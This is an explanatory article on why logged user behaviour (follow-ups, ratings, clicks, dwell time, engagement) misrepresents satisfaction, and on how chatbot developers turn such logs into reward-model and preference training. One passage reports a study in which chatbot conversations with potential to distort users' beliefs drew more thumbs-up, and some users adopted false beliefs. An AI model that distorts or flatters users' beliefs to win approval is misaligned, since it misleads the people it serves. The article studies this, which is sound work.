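# Frustration misread as satisfaction in training data from user interactions

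## What do interaction logs record, and why are they used for training?

An interaction log records what users did with a product. A search engine's log contains queries, clicks and the time of each. A chatbot's log contains messages, edits, retries (requests for another answer to the same question, often made with a button) and occasional ratings. Companies use these logs to judge whether a product works, and some also train the product on them. But the logs don't record why users acted as they did. Pleased and struggling users often do the same thing, so a developer who treats that action as a sign of success will count some failures as successes, and may then train a system to produce more of those failures.

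Satisfied and dissatisfied users can leave the same message in an interaction log. For example, a user who gets a chart from a chatbot might reply, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), who give this message as an example in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reasonably take it to imply that the first answer fell short, but a user who likes the chart and has just decided to put it in a presentation could type the same words. Both logs would show one answer and one further message. A team that tracks engagement, meaning the amount of use (clicks, minutes, queries, messages), would count both as positive, while a team that treats every follow-up as a complaint would count both as negative. Some messages express both satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Liu and colleagues found a user who praised an answer and, in the same line, asked the model to continue from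 step 17.

### Ratings, and why developers look past them

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives through a control such as a star rating or a thumbs-up, whether or not the product asked for it. Implicit feedback is a judgement that somebody else infers from the user's behaviour or the wording of later messages. In web search, the signals include dwell time (the time between opening a page and leaving it), reformulation (rewording the query and searching again) and abandonment (leaving without any further click, message or rating). For chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists possible signals such as whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message and whether the user comes back the next day. Next-day return is a short-range version of retention, the share of users who still come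 back after a set number of days.

A single button can produce both implicit and explicit feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents ChatGPT's feedback controls as of May 2023. Besides the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the interface had a button for regenerating an answer. Pressing it was implicit feedback, and users could then give explicit feedback by answering whether the new answer was better, worse or the same.

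Model developers want implicit feedback because ratings are scarce. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common estimate that 1 to 3% of users give ratings, which goes back to a software vendor's blog. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives firmer numbers, based on nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The logs cover 372 software developers and about 36,000 turns. The developers rated roughly 200 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of the conversations. Nam and colleagues think people at work aren't motivated to stop and press a button.

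Feedback rates are quite different for other products, partly because people count different things. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports on BlenderBot 3, a public research chatbot, from August to November 2022. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, but 19% of conversations contained at least one rating, and 31% of users gave at least one. The feedback rate is therefore about 5% when counted by message and almost a third when counted by user, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

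Users who rate responses are not a representative sample of all users. This is a worse problem than the scarcity of ratings, since a large chatbot can collect many ratings even at a rate of a tenth of a percent. In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The association was weak, and the sample was young, mostly male and recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, so the survey cannot establish the size of the skew among users in general. The mix of raters may also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a rising trend in rated conversations and could not rule out that different people had started rating.

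Interaction logs contain little explicit evidence that users are satisfied. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages in its data contain positive feedback, because users who have what they need often stop replying.

### From log to label to training

Developers must decide what the entries in a raw log mean before they can train a model on it. Han and colleagues describe the decisions they made for Meta's chatbot.

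They first chose a signal, the heart or "Love" reaction, which users can add to an answer by holding a finger on it. They call this implicit feedback, though a deliberate reaction better fits the definition of explicit feedback. They admit that such choices often start from "vibes". They say that the heart's meaning is plain, that there are enough hearts to use, and that users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. This last check compares one proxy for satisfaction with another, since people also return to products they merely need.

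Next they turned the signal into a proxy label, which is computed from behaviour instead of a direct judgement. An answer with a heart got a 1 and an answer without one got a 0. The 0 is less reliable because it covers answers that users disliked, answers they liked but did not mark, and answers they never finished reading. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so almost all the labels were 0. To give the model more positive examples to learn from, the team assembled a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10%.

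They trained a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters on these examples as a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can choose between them or train another model on the scores. It took in up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the answer, and estimated the probability that the answer would receive a heart. Developers build reward models because these models can score answers that no user has seen.

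In the final step, a larger Llama model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt. The team's software selected one by score, and training shifted the larger model towards the selected answer. Two further reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, limited the influence of the hearts. By this stage, any mistake in the labels is part of a numerical score, where it is much harder to spot. Han and colleagues call the hearts practical proxies and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

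The other common method skips the reward model and uses preference pairs, each with two answers to the same request, one marked as better. Wang and colleagues started with chatbot conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had already assigned SAT and DSAT labels, industry shorthand for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in a turn or session. About 5% of the conversations had SAT labels and 12% had DSAT labels, so most had neither. An answer that a user had complained about became the "rejected" half of a pair. For the "chosen" half, the model under training wrote a new answer, given the complaint and an instruction to do better. Training then raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model.

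In the chart example, the version without an axis label is rejected and the version with one is chosen. Misreading the user's feelings would do little damage here, because a labelled axis is an improvement whatever the user felt. It would do more damage if the follow-up had been a new idea that could not have been predicted from the first request, because the model would then learn to avoid an answer that had served its purpose.

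### What the label is supposed to stand for

Discussions of "good" interactions often conflate satisfaction, task success, frustration and struggle. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement that their need was met. Task success means that the need was in fact met, for example that the code runs or the train leaves at the stated time. Frustration is annoyance at difficulty along the way. Struggle is visible extra effort to get what one wants, whether or not it ends in success. Only struggle appears more or less directly in a log, and even then an observer has to decide how much effort counts as extra.

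People often feel frustrated even when they succeed. In *Predicting Searcher Frustration*, Feild, Allan and Jones (2010) asked participants to find difficult information with a search engine and rate their frustration. Participants reported some frustration on half of all queries and on a third of the tasks they completed successfully. The tasks were hard by design, so everyday searching is presumably less frustrating. Still, a label that treated frustration as failure would have mislabeled many of the successful tasks.

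The opposite case, a contented user with a bad answer, is more troublesome for training because the user's behaviour may not reveal it. Nam and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of their own method, since a developer may be happy with code that is plausible but subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct reply they don't understand. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of something similar when they used an automated classifier to flag conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than normal. The flag marks a risk and does not prove that any given answer was false. But in a group of about 50 cases where users had visibly adopted elaborate false beliefs, most users said they still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. Collecting more ratings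 would add to this problem rather than correct it.

### How much a follow-up message tells

In an invented example, a label only has to separate good answers from bad ones, and we know which are which. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are good and 300 are bad. Users write again after 20% of the good answers, because they want to build on them, and after 60% of the bad ones, because they still need help.

Users follow up on 140 of the 700 good answers (0.2 × 700) and 180 of the 300 bad ones (0.6 × 300), or 320 answers in all. About 56% of these follow-ups (180 / 320) come after bad answers, so a team that counts a follow-up as a success is wrong more often than right. The other 680 answers get no follow-up, and 120 of them, about 18%, are bad. These 120 are invisible failures, meaning bad answers to which the user shows no overt reaction.

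Both results depend heavily on how good the product already is. With the two habits held fixed at 20% and 60%:

| Good answers | Answers followed by another message | Bad answers among follow-ups | Bad answers among silent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 75% | 33% |
| 70% | 32% | 56% | 18% |
| 75% | 30% | 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 24% | 25% | 5% |

A follow-up triples the odds that the answer was bad (60% / 20%), and silence halves them (40% / 80%), whatever the overall share of good answers. But most follow-ups come after bad answers only when that share is below 75%. A team that labels follow-ups as a sign of failure could improve its product past that threshold and find that most of the answers it flags are now good.

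The opposite rule, that every follow-up marks a bad answer and every silence a good one, does better, though not by much. When 70% of the answers are good, it mislabels 260 of the 1,000 (140 good answers with follow-ups and 120 bad answers without them), while calling every answer good would mislabel 300. When 90% are good, the rule mislabels 220 and calling every answer good mislabels only 100. A team can still use follow-ups to decide which conversations to inspect first, but they are a poor basis for judging individual answers.

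Users' habits vary with the task. A long programming job brings more follow-ups than a question about a capital city, whether the answers are good or bad, so a developer who pools logs from both will partly be measuring task difficulty.

### Two public collections of conversations

Companies seldom release their logs, so much of the outside research on chat leans on two public collections.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers host models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone who agreed to have their conversations published could use them without an account. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, the team gathered about a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, 76% of them with GPT-3.5 and 24% with GPT-4. Requests for help with writing dominated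 the English prompts, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that most users came from the IT community, with an extra share from the Reddit forums where the link circulated. Only about 41% of the conversations go beyond a single exchange, so the other 59% contain no follow-up message from the user to interpret.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of the same name, which holds a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. The conversations took place on a free website that required no registration. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two anonymous models in the "Chatbot Arena", or choose two models to compare. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default, and fewer than 1% are with GPT-4. The site collected votes between models, but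 the released dataset has no preference labels, so anyone studying user satisfaction has to infer it from the text.

Liu and colleagues describe LMSYS users as evaluating models and WildChat users as doing everyday tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. A tester's second message may just be the next test rather than an expression of pleasure or struggle.

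WildChat is closer to ordinary use, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) warn against taking it as typical. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, they compared its larger successor, WildChat-4.8M, with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that practised "power users" were heavily over-represented in WildChat. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but its later months contain large numbers of identical templates that look like the work of programs calling the model, and Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. The usable conversations are therefore mostly from 2023 and 2024, with models much weaker than those of late 2026. If answers have improved since then and users' habits have not changed, a follow-up today is less likely to mean failure than the same message did in either collection.

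## Can a worse product raise its engagement figures?

In the invented example above, users wrote again three times as often after a bad answer as after a good one. If people who search the web do something similar, a search engine will get more queries when its results get worse, as Microsoft once saw by accident.

### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed people very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. The test was a controlled experiment, or A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to the existing product (the control) or a changed version (the treatment) and compares what the two groups do.

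This looked like excellent news. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, revenue per search and query share, which is Bing's portion of searches on all search engines. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if short-term figures like these matched the company's goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

Kohavi and colleagues attribute the rise in queries to people searching again after finding nothing useful, and the rise in revenue to people clicking on more advertisements. The advertisements could attract more clicks without improving, because they only had to look useful next to bad results. The researchers compare the effect to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses customers to its competitors.

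### Which part of the query count should grow

Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The same query entered twice in a row within 30 minutes counts as one distinct query.

Bing wants more users per month, but an experiment can't measure that, because the experimenters decide how many people get each version. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often. Distinct queries per session should fall, on the condition that people still finish what they came to do. A company that looks only at the total can't tell a gain in visits from a loss in efficiency, as some invented numbers for one user's month illustrate:

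| Results | Sessions | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Poor, at first | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22.05 |
| Poor, some months later | 8.5 | 2.25 | 19.1 |

In the second row, total queries are 10% higher even though the user visits 2% less often. If each session keeps taking 2.25 queries, the total won't drop below its starting point until visits have fallen by more than 11%, so a team that watches total queries would learn about the problem only then.

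The condition on queries per session matters because people also search less when they give up. Someone who used to need two searches to find a bus timetable might now search only once, either because the first search finds it or because they give up and ask a neighbour. Kohavi and colleagues would prefer to count queries per task, but tasks are hard to identify in a log, so they use sessions instead. They also warn that a search engine can go wrong by paying more for advertisements that bring in visitors with long sessions, because a long session may just mean that the visitor is frustrated.

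Google also moved away from raw query counts, according to *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (The Star, 2023), which reports testimony from the company's antitrust trial. In early 2019, Google spent seven weeks in a declared emergency over slowing query growth. Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote in a draft email that his team could easily increase queries for a while in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction. He testified that Google would never do these things. He and the head of advertising later agreed to replace the query metric with one that counts groups of queries. If a failed search and its rewording fall in the same group, the rewording would no longer add to the count.

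### Why sessions per user reacts slowly

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to decide whether to adopt a change. But sessions per user hardly moves in a short experiment, and running the experiment longer helps less than one would expect.

Part of the reason is statistical. The uncertainty in a measured percentage change is roughly proportional to CV / √n, where n is the number of users and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For most measures, CV stays constant as n grows, so a longer experiment gives a more precise estimate. But for sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that the standard deviation grows faster than the mean over time, so CV also grows and cancels the benefit of the extra users. Over 31 days, CV / √n changed by less than 10%. If the smallest change an experiment can detect after one week is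 1%, running it for four weeks will barely lower that threshold. To halve it, the company needs about four times as many users each day.

People also take time to change their habits. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, measured this delay in an experiment on 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine. For 47 days in early 2011, the treatment group got an older, less sophisticated ranking program. A search for "yahoo email", for example, no longer returned the Yahoo mail page first. On the first day, distinct queries per session were over 2% higher in the treatment group, and they stayed about 1% higher for two weeks. Sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, and the decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

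The three-day rise in sessions is weaker evidence than the rise in queries because it never reached statistical significance. Kohavi and colleagues warn that noise often looks like a trend in the first days of an experiment. Bad results could also produce a real rise, since someone who gives up at lunch and tries again in the evening has made two sessions out of one unfinished task. Sessions per user can therefore still suffer from the problem it is supposed to solve.

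The damage looked tiny across the whole treatment group, whose users were active on 4.500 days on average, against 4.515 in the control group. Most treated users had seen little change in the top three results, which get most of the clicks. Song and colleagues therefore picked out about 5,000 treated users who first met a badly degraded result after the third week, and compared them with a similar number from the control group. These treated users made more distinct queries than the control users for six or seven days, then gradually came to make fewer. Their daily sessions dropped by 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% later. The share of their queries made just to find a known website, such as Facebook, rose from 42% to 52%. Song and colleagues conclude that people first worked harder and then stopped trusting the search engine with difficult questions. They advise companies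 not to celebrate good results from the first few days.

The effects of a bad experience can also outlast the experiment. Kohavi and colleagues describe another Bing bug where affected users had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour three months later. If a company reuses the same groups of people for its next experiment, it may attribute the effects of the old bug to the new feature.

Small gains are just as hard to establish. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper on how Microsoft teams misread their metrics, reports that very few experiments improve a key Bing satisfaction metric that predicts whether users will return. One experiment seemed to improve it, with a p-value of 0.029, but the improvement disappeared when the team reran the experiment with twice the traffic.

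Sessions per user can rise in each of two groups of users without rising overall. In a test of a new Bing ranking program, the figure rose both among people who saw a certain kind of extra link and among people who didn't, only because the new program showed the links to fewer people. Those who moved from the first group to the second were less active than the group they left and more active than the group they joined, so both averages rose.

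### How people cope with bad results

The Bing experiments recorded what people did but not whether they found what they wanted. Smith and Kantor tested this directly in *User Adaptation* (2008). They paid 36 people to look for good sources of information on 12 topics, and offered a $40 bonus to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Everyone searched Google through a server that could alter the results.

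All participants got normal results for their first four searches. For the next four, a third of them, the control group, continued as before. Another third got lists that started at Google's 300th result, and the rest got lists that usually started there but sometimes started at the 120th or the first. Smith and Kantor estimated how much each person, each topic and each position in the sequence affected the results, and subtracted those effects. They then compared the change in each of the other two groups between the two sets of searches with the control group's.

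Neither group with bad results differed significantly from the control group in the number of good sources found or the time taken. Both groups spotted a larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens than the control group did. People with consistently bad lists searched faster, entering about 0.27 more queries per minute than the control group, when the experiment's overall average was around 0.85. They also seem to have lowered their standards, since more of the sources they marked as good were bad. People with the inconsistent lists did not speed up, perhaps because they saw a greater variety of results.

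Smith and Kantor's data don't justify their conclusion that people with the degraded systems were as successful as the others. People with consistently bad lists found 0.6 fewer good sources per search than the control group, and the average was only 1.7. With 12 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but it could also be a real loss of about a third. Smith and Kantor themselves raise another possible explanation for the better spotting of good results, which is that people with plenty of them may have stopped marking them once they had enough.

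Other experiments conflict on whether people search more when results are worse. Smith and Kantor cite a 2001 study by Turpin and Hersh, in which users of a weaker search system answered as many questions correctly as users of a better one but needed three times as many queries. On a second task in that study, the number of queries did not differ significantly. In her later doctoral dissertation, Smith again found that people submit queries faster when results are worse. But *Fading Away* (2013), which compared a commercial search system with a deliberately degraded version, found no change in how often people reworded their queries, how far down the list they looked or how long they took. They avoided the bad results instead. People often search more when results are bad, but a company can't rely on this to detect the problem.

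### Clicks that come from confusion

Confusion can also raise engagement figures in products other than search. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news portal. A button at the top normally opened the Outlook website. The treatment version replaced it with a mail button that opened the mail program on the user's computer. Clicks on the button in that position rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%.

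Measures of retention and satisfaction did not change significantly, and the extra clicks declined day by day. Dmitriev and colleagues believe that people kept pressing the button because they expected it to open the website, and may have pressed its neighbour to check whether the other buttons still worked. They can't be certain, but they stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users. The cause was clearer in a test on the Windows Store, Microsoft's app shop, where views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages were blank and people kept trying to open them. Microsoft now has automatic alerts for large unexpected changes in either direction, because teams tend to investigate only the bad ones.

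A slower page can also raise the number of recorded clicks even if people don't click more often. Kohavi and colleagues found this after adding code that ran whenever somebody clicked on a search result. When a user leaves a page, many browsers cancel the message that reports the click to the server. The added code kept users on the page slightly longer, so more of these messages arrived. Internet Explorer did not cancel them, so a team can recognise the error when the increase comes only from other browsers.

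### Evidence from AI search and assistants

Published experiments on AI products have not reproduced the Bing result, but some have found that user activity can change without a matching change in quality. *Seek and You Shall Find* (2026) tested an AI companion that suggests ways to improve a web search. People with the companion entered 1.96 queries on average, against 1.12 without it, and looked at about twice as many results. Their answers were correct 73.0% of the time, against 73.2% without it. A team that used query counts to measure quality would have recorded a 75% improvement, even though accuracy did not improve. The extra searching was not necessarily wasted, since the companion may have helped slightly on harder tasks and some users welcomed the push to read more widely.

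Activity can also fall without a matching change in experience. In early 2026 Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen had over 1,000 people install a browser extension that removed the AI summaries above Google's search results for a randomly chosen group. They report in ProMarket that when a summary appeared, it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the summaries did not improve users' experience of search. A company could interpret the lost clicks as a failure or as time saved, but neither interpretation would match what the users reported.

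The closest example of a degraded assistant comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent. It gave two groups of users the same model, but only one group's agent could search the code by meaning (semantic search). According to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), dissatisfied requests were 2.2% more common without the search tool. In larger projects, users with the tool kept 2.6% more of the agent's code. Both differences are small, and a count of complaints doesn't measure whether total use rose or fell.

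## What do clicks and reading time say about satisfaction?

The Bing experiments compared large groups of users. To learn what a single click or visit means, researchers need behaviour and satisfaction ratings from the same person. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005) collected both for *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*. Their participants used a browser that recorded their searches and prompted them to rate their satisfaction. The researchers tried to predict these ratings from signals such as clicks, the time spent on each result and how the session ended.

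Researchers found a strong association between behaviour and satisfaction. Short visits to a result tended to go with dissatisfaction, and so did four or more clicks on the results of one query. Counting clicks as successes can therefore mistake frustration for satisfaction. A first click may be a good sign, but someone who opens a fourth result has often failed to find the answer in the first three. This is only a tendency, since someone comparing hotels might open four results and be happy with all of them.

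### Clicks depend on position and promise

People choose a search result when they have seen only its title, a short extract and an address, which Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) together call the abstract. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, they used eye tracking to study how people choose. Students at Cornell University answered ten questions, starting each search from Google. The students looked at the first and second abstracts about equally often but clicked on the first far more.

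This could mean that Google usually puts the best result first. To check, Joachims and colleagues ran a second round in which they swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the abstracts by how promising they looked.

The students did respond to quality. Excluding the reversed lists, students who clicked on only one of the top two results chose the first in 34 of 36 cases when the judges preferred its abstract, but they still chose it in 15 of 24 cases when the judges preferred the second. The numbers are small, with usable eye recordings from only 16 students in this round, but they fit what Joachims and colleagues call trust bias, the tendency to click on the top result partly because the search engine put it there.

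Clicks also depend on which other results are shown. Students with reversed lists clicked on less relevant abstracts than the others did, presumably because they were choosing the best of the results available. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query compared with 0.80 for normal lists. In the Bing bug, however, bad results led to more clicks on advertisements, which Joachims and colleagues had removed from the pages they showed students. The number of clicks can therefore rise or fall when results get worse.

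Clicks are more useful for comparing results. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, that suggests the third looked better. These inferred preferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement between two judges. The rule worked about as well on swapped and reversed lists, because it applies only when the user has gone against the search engine's order.

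Another rule prefers a clicked result to an unclicked one directly below it. It scored 84.1% in the first round, but it would have scored 62.4% even if users had always clicked the top result without reading the results. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore comes from repeating Google's ranking.

Comparisons are enough to improve a ranking. In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais (2006) found that adding behaviour data improved the order of the top results in a test with over 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions. But comparisons can't establish that anyone was satisfied, because the best of ten useless pages can win every comparison and still leave the user without an answer.

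### Where the 30-second rule came from

A click on a misleading abstract usually leads to a short visit, so a popular rule counts a click as a sign of satisfaction only if the user stays for at least 30 seconds. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) credit this threshold to Fox and colleagues. In *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*, Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues (2015) at the Russian search company Yandex instead classed only visits of 60 seconds or more as long.

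Kim and colleagues give two examples where the 30-second rule fails. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a difficult page that did not satisfy them. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and was satisfied after 19 seconds on an easy page.

To see how the right threshold varies, Kim and colleagues took 91,000 clicks from a commercial search engine's logs. They labelled a click as dissatisfied if the user then reworded the query and as satisfied otherwise. This is a crude assumption, as they admit, but it gave them enough data to study different kinds of page separately. For each kind, they fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks, using the gamma distribution, a standard model of waiting times:

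p(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

Here t is the dwell time, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. The gamma function Γ(k) is part of a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The curves differed with the difficulty of the text:

| Reading difficulty | Most typical dissatisfied visit | Point where the satisfied curve becomes higher |
|---|---|---|
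| Easy | Very short | About 160 seconds |
| Moderate | About 30 seconds | About 175 seconds |
| Difficult | Over 50 seconds | Over 200 seconds |

On pages of moderate difficulty, then, the most common length for a dissatisfied visit is about 30 seconds, the threshold at which the 30-second rule counts a visit as satisfied. Topic also matters. The curves crossed at about 210 seconds when people had opened pages about computer companies for technical help, and much earlier for shopping pages.

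It would be a mistake to replace 30 seconds with 160, however. Kim and colleagues used equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, whereas in ordinary traffic most clicks are satisfied. The odds that a visit of length t was satisfied are:

odds = (height of satisfied curve at t / height of dissatisfied curve at t) × (satisfied clicks / dissatisfied clicks)

The first factor is 1 where the curves cross, so only the second matters. Kim and colleagues had human assessors judge a random sample of clicks, and 82.8% were judged satisfied, which makes the second factor about 4.8. A 160-second visit to an easy page would then have about an 83% chance of being satisfied, not 50%. This calculation is rough because the curves and the sample used different kinds of label. But it helps explain how a threshold as low as 30 seconds can seem to work, since most of the clicks it accepts would have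 been satisfied anyway.

### Longer visits can also mean harder work

The 30-second rule assumes that people spend more time on pages they find useful. Kelly and Belkin tested this assumption in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004). They gave seven doctoral students laptops and recorded their online activity for 14 weeks. Each week, the students sorted the pages they had seen by task and rated how useful each one had been. Kelly and Belkin found no general relationship between a page's usefulness and how long it was displayed. Display times differed significantly between tasks and between students. A study of seven people can't show how common this is, and Kelly and Belkin don't claim that it can. Kim and colleagues wrongly cite the study as evidence that reading time and relevance are correlated.

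Kelly and Belkin also found that dwell time is hard to measure. They had planned to use times recorded on the students' laptops, but the software kept failing, so for many pages they had only times calculated from the requests that passed through a server. For the 2,776 pages with both measurements, the correlation between the two was only 0.013, and they threw out the server times. Companies that see only their own server's records have to estimate dwell time from the gap before the user's next action, as Kim and colleagues did, and that gap may include a phone call or time spent on another page.

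People also spend more time on harder search tasks. In *Task difficulty and domain knowledge effects on information search*, 40 people did two easy search tasks, with many relevant documents to find, and three difficult ones, with very few. On the difficult tasks, they spent significantly longer on the pages of search results and opened significantly more documents. The effect of difficulty on the time they spent reading documents depended on how much they already knew about the subject.

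Researchers at Google found similar signs of trouble in *How does search behavior change as search becomes more difficult?* (2010). They watched 23 people search in a laboratory, then tested their observations on 179 people, who did 22 tasks each on average. When tasks were hard, people in the study spent longer on result pages and used more varied queries and more advanced search operations, according to *Modeling Action-level Satisfaction for Search Task Satisfaction Prediction* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2014).

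A long stay on a search results page suggests that people are having trouble choosing, while a long stay on a document may mean that it is useful, or that it is difficult and they don't yet know whether it is useful. A company that adds time on results pages to time on documents can't tell which has grown. If its users start bringing harder questions, its average dwell time can rise while satisfaction falls.

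Short visits are just as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe a woman who wanted to know which metals float on water. She entered five queries, switched from Google to Bing and back, and opened four pages, for 2, 3, 5 and 15 seconds. Under the 30-second rule, none of these visits would count as a sign of satisfaction. Yet she said she had found the answer, and an editor confirmed that it was correct. Her last query named lithium, sodium and potassium, so she had probably worked out part of the answer already and needed only a few seconds to check it.

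People also differ in how they behave when satisfied. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction*, which used logs from a large search engine, found that models fitted to individuals or groups of similar searchers predicted satisfaction better than a single model for everyone. A fixed reading-time threshold may therefore overestimate satisfaction among slow readers and underestimate it among fast ones.

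### When attention is not approval

Social media companies also use time and clicks to decide what to show, but their users often aren't looking for anything in particular. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted.

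In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from that person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each participant both sets, usually mixed in random order. For every tweet, they asked several questions, including how it made the participant feel and whether the participant wanted to see others like it.

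The table gives the differences, in standard deviations (SD), between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones. The SD measures how much answers about the most recent tweets varied.

| Answer about the tweet | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see more like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |

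Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better, but they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. The company would have been wrong about political tweets, and only barely right overall, if it had taken that extra time as proof that people preferred the algorithm's tweets.

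But people can be angry without being dissatisfied. Across all tweets, the algorithm made people angrier but slightly happier (+0.12 SD), and they still wanted marginally more of what it chose. Someone may be glad to have read about an injustice that made them angry. What people say they want is not always good for them or for others. When Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets that each person wanted most, the selection contained less anger, but also fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

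The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets in a survey instead of scrolling past them. Milli and colleagues also measured reactions at a single moment, so their results can't show whether people later regretted the time they spent.

A frustrated searcher and an angry Twitter user can both push up engagement. The searcher does it by struggling to find something, while the Twitter user does it because the algorithm correctly predicted what would hold their attention, which doesn't mean they wanted to see it. Software that looks for signs of struggle, such as reworded queries, would miss the Twitter user's anger, because staring at an infuriating tweet takes no extra effort.

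Milli and colleagues note that explicit feedback is scarce on social media too, so engagement is still the main target. Some researchers therefore use the survey answers they do have to decide which behaviour to trust. In an earlier paper, Milli and others proposed counting passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with users' stated preferences and helps predict them. A long look at a tweet would then count in its favour only if people who look for longer also tend to say they want more like it. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proposed relying on when people return to the platform, which needs no survey but has the same weakness as other retention measures.

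### What several signals can do together

In web search, combinations of signals predict satisfaction much better than dwell time does. Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on 3,204 clicks that human assessors had labelled, half of them satisfied and half dissatisfied:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Topic, reading difficulty and type of query, without dwell time | 73.7% |
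| The same, plus raw dwell time | 74.2% |
| The same, plus dwell time compared with the curves for similar pages | 80.9% |

Dwell time, or how long a user stays on a page, predicts satisfaction little better than guessing (which would be right half the time) when used alone. Kim and colleagues predicted satisfaction far better from the kind of page and query, without using dwell time. Dwell time became useful only once they compared it with normal times for similar pages.

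But the assessors were not the searchers, so the 80.9% measures agreement with outside observers. Wang and colleagues used 7,306 search tasks from 153 people, who rated each of their own tasks as soon as they finished it. Their model estimates satisfaction with each query and click as well as with the whole task, so it allows for a successful task with many failed steps, like the search for floating metals. It correctly predicted whether the searcher was satisfied in 89.3% of the tasks.

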